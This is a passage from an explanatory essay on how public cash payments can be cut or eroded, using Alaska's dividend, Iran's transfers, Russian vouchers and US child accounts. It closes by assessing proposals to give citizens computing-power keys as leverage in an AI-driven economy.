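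A state senator sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money. Legislators had to approve the dividend every year like any other spending, and the governor could veto it. In 2018 they also began using the fund's earnings to pay for public services, so the dividend has since competed with schools and roads for the same money.

Voters did react. Walker dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend and repay what people had lost. But Dunleavy couldn't persuade the legislature to agree. Payments rose to $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high and he was running for re-election, then fell to $1,000 in 2025. The old formula is still in state law and would have paid more than three times as much that year.

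In 2026 the legislature set the dividend at $1,000 again and added $200 to help with energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), a release from the governor's office. The basic dividend was the same as in 1982, when $1,000 bought more than three times as much. Applicants had to have lived in Alaska throughout 2025 and intend to stay indefinitely, as 方 reports in *阿拉斯加州將向居民發放 1200 美元現金 能源補助納入其中* (2026). The state also denies the dividend to some people with felony convictions, so the payment is not entirely unconditional.

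Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend is $1,200 per person this year, which is too little to live on. In White's *How to make the most of this year’s $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (2026), a financial adviser suggests dividing it equally among spending, saving and splurging. But the dividend matters to families with little other investment income. Keithley notes in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* (2026) that American households in the middle fifth by income averaged about $1,300 from interest, dividends and rent in 2024. An Alaskan family of four gets $4,800 from the dividend. Keithley argues that cutting it to fund the government therefore hurts poor and middle-income families most.

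Alaska's history shows that a popular payment can shrink even when nearly every voter receives it. Politicians may still have been responding to the public, because Alaskans also wanted good schools and no state income tax, and the state couldn't afford everything once oil revenue had fallen. A government funded by AI profits might face similar choices whenever those profits dropped.

### Iran's payments and inflation

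Iran's government reduced the value of its payments without voting to cut them. In December 2010 it sharply raised the price of fuel, which it had kept very low, and began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials (about $45) a month as compensation. The money made a large difference to poor families. But the government hardly changed the amount as prices rose, and by early 2022 the payment bought only about a tenth of what it had at the start.

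A fixed payment loses half its value in about four years if prices rise by 20% a year. Politicians can let this happen without announcing a cut, and people may find it harder to organize against a slow loss than a sudden one. In 2022 Iran's government introduced larger payments for most households when it ended subsidies for imported food. In January 2026, during protests over the economy, it announced a new monthly allowance worth about $7 a person. The protests continued, and security forces killed thousands of people.

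The larger payments suggest that Iranians had some leverage when the government needed them to accept higher prices. They couldn't use it afterwards to protect the value of the payments. A rule that raised payments along with prices would have helped, but only if the government followed it and measured prices honestly.

### Who could take the income away

The same amount of money can be much safer in one form than in another. Some forms also give people something to withhold if the payer breaks its promise.

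| Source of income | Example | How people could lose it | What they could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Alaska's dividend | Legislators vote for a smaller payment | Their votes |
| Constitutional fund | The savings in Alaska's fund | Politicians amend or ignore the constitution | Their votes |
| Individually owned shares | Alaska Native corporations | Owners sell, or the government seizes or heavily taxes the shares | Their votes as shareholders |
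| Keys to computing power | Proposed, not yet tried | The government disables the keys or builds data centers without them | Computing power |

Most basic incomes governments are now trying depend on budgets. In 2026 South Korea began a two-year pilot that pays residents of ten shrinking rural counties 150,000 won a month, about $100, in vouchers they must spend locally. The pilot will end in 2027 unless politicians extend it.

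A fund can be safer if the law makes it hard to spend. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's savings but not the dividend, and the savings have grown to more than $80 billion while the dividend has shrunk. Dunleavy proposed guaranteeing the dividend in the constitution as well, but legislators never put the proposal to the voters. The Marshall Islands, a small Pacific country, began paying its resident citizens about $200 every three months in late 2025. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States helped to finance, so the payments depend partly on a foreign government.

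Governments can also give people shares of their own. In 1992 Russia offered every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were rising quickly, and many people sold their vouchers for very little or put them into funds that failed. A few businessmen soon controlled much of the country's industry. When Congress settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971, it gave about 80,000 people shares in new corporations and banned them from selling the shares for twenty years. It later extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it, so ownership remained widely spread.

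The United States is now trying individual ownership on a larger scale. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that own shares in American companies, and the child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18. At 7% growth a year, the $1,000 would be worth about $3,400 by then, far too little to live on. Fund managers usually vote the shares on investors' behalf, so the children will own part of many companies without a say in how those companies are run.

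Shares have another advantage, because workers who own part of the profits from automation can spend some of them. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, this spending would reduce, but not eliminate, the job cuts that lower firms' combined profits.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes giving people power as well as money. It suggests taxing AI services and returning some of the revenue to the public, but warns that a government could later withhold it. It therefore also proposes giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate that portion or lease it out, and refusing to do so would be like a worker refusing to work. In 2024, Sam Altman similarly imagined giving everyone a share of an advanced AI model's computing power to use, sell or donate.

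Most threats that people could make against an automated economy weaken as it grows, because a fixed amount of damage matters less. The keys would avoid this weakness as long as the share of computing that requires them didn't shrink. Suppose a country has 100 data centers of equal size, and 60 of them run only with citizens' keys. If a third of citizens withheld their keys, 20 centers' worth of computing would stop. If the country later had 1,000 data centers and still required keys for 60% of them, the same refusal would stop 200, again a fifth of the total. But if none of the new centers needed keys, it would stop only 20, or 2%.

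Like the cryptographic keys described earlier, these would therefore protect people only as long as new systems required them. Citizens would also have to keep control of their keys. Poor people might take cash for a twenty-year lease on their keys, much as Russians sold their vouchers, and then have nothing to withhold. The law could limit leases to a month at a time, but that would make the keys less valuable to companies planning long projects.

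Citizens who withheld their keys would also lose the rent, so they would need something else to live on. A basic income could serve as their strike fund, as Wright hoped it would for workers. If the government they were striking against paid that income, it could try to end the strike by stopping the payments.
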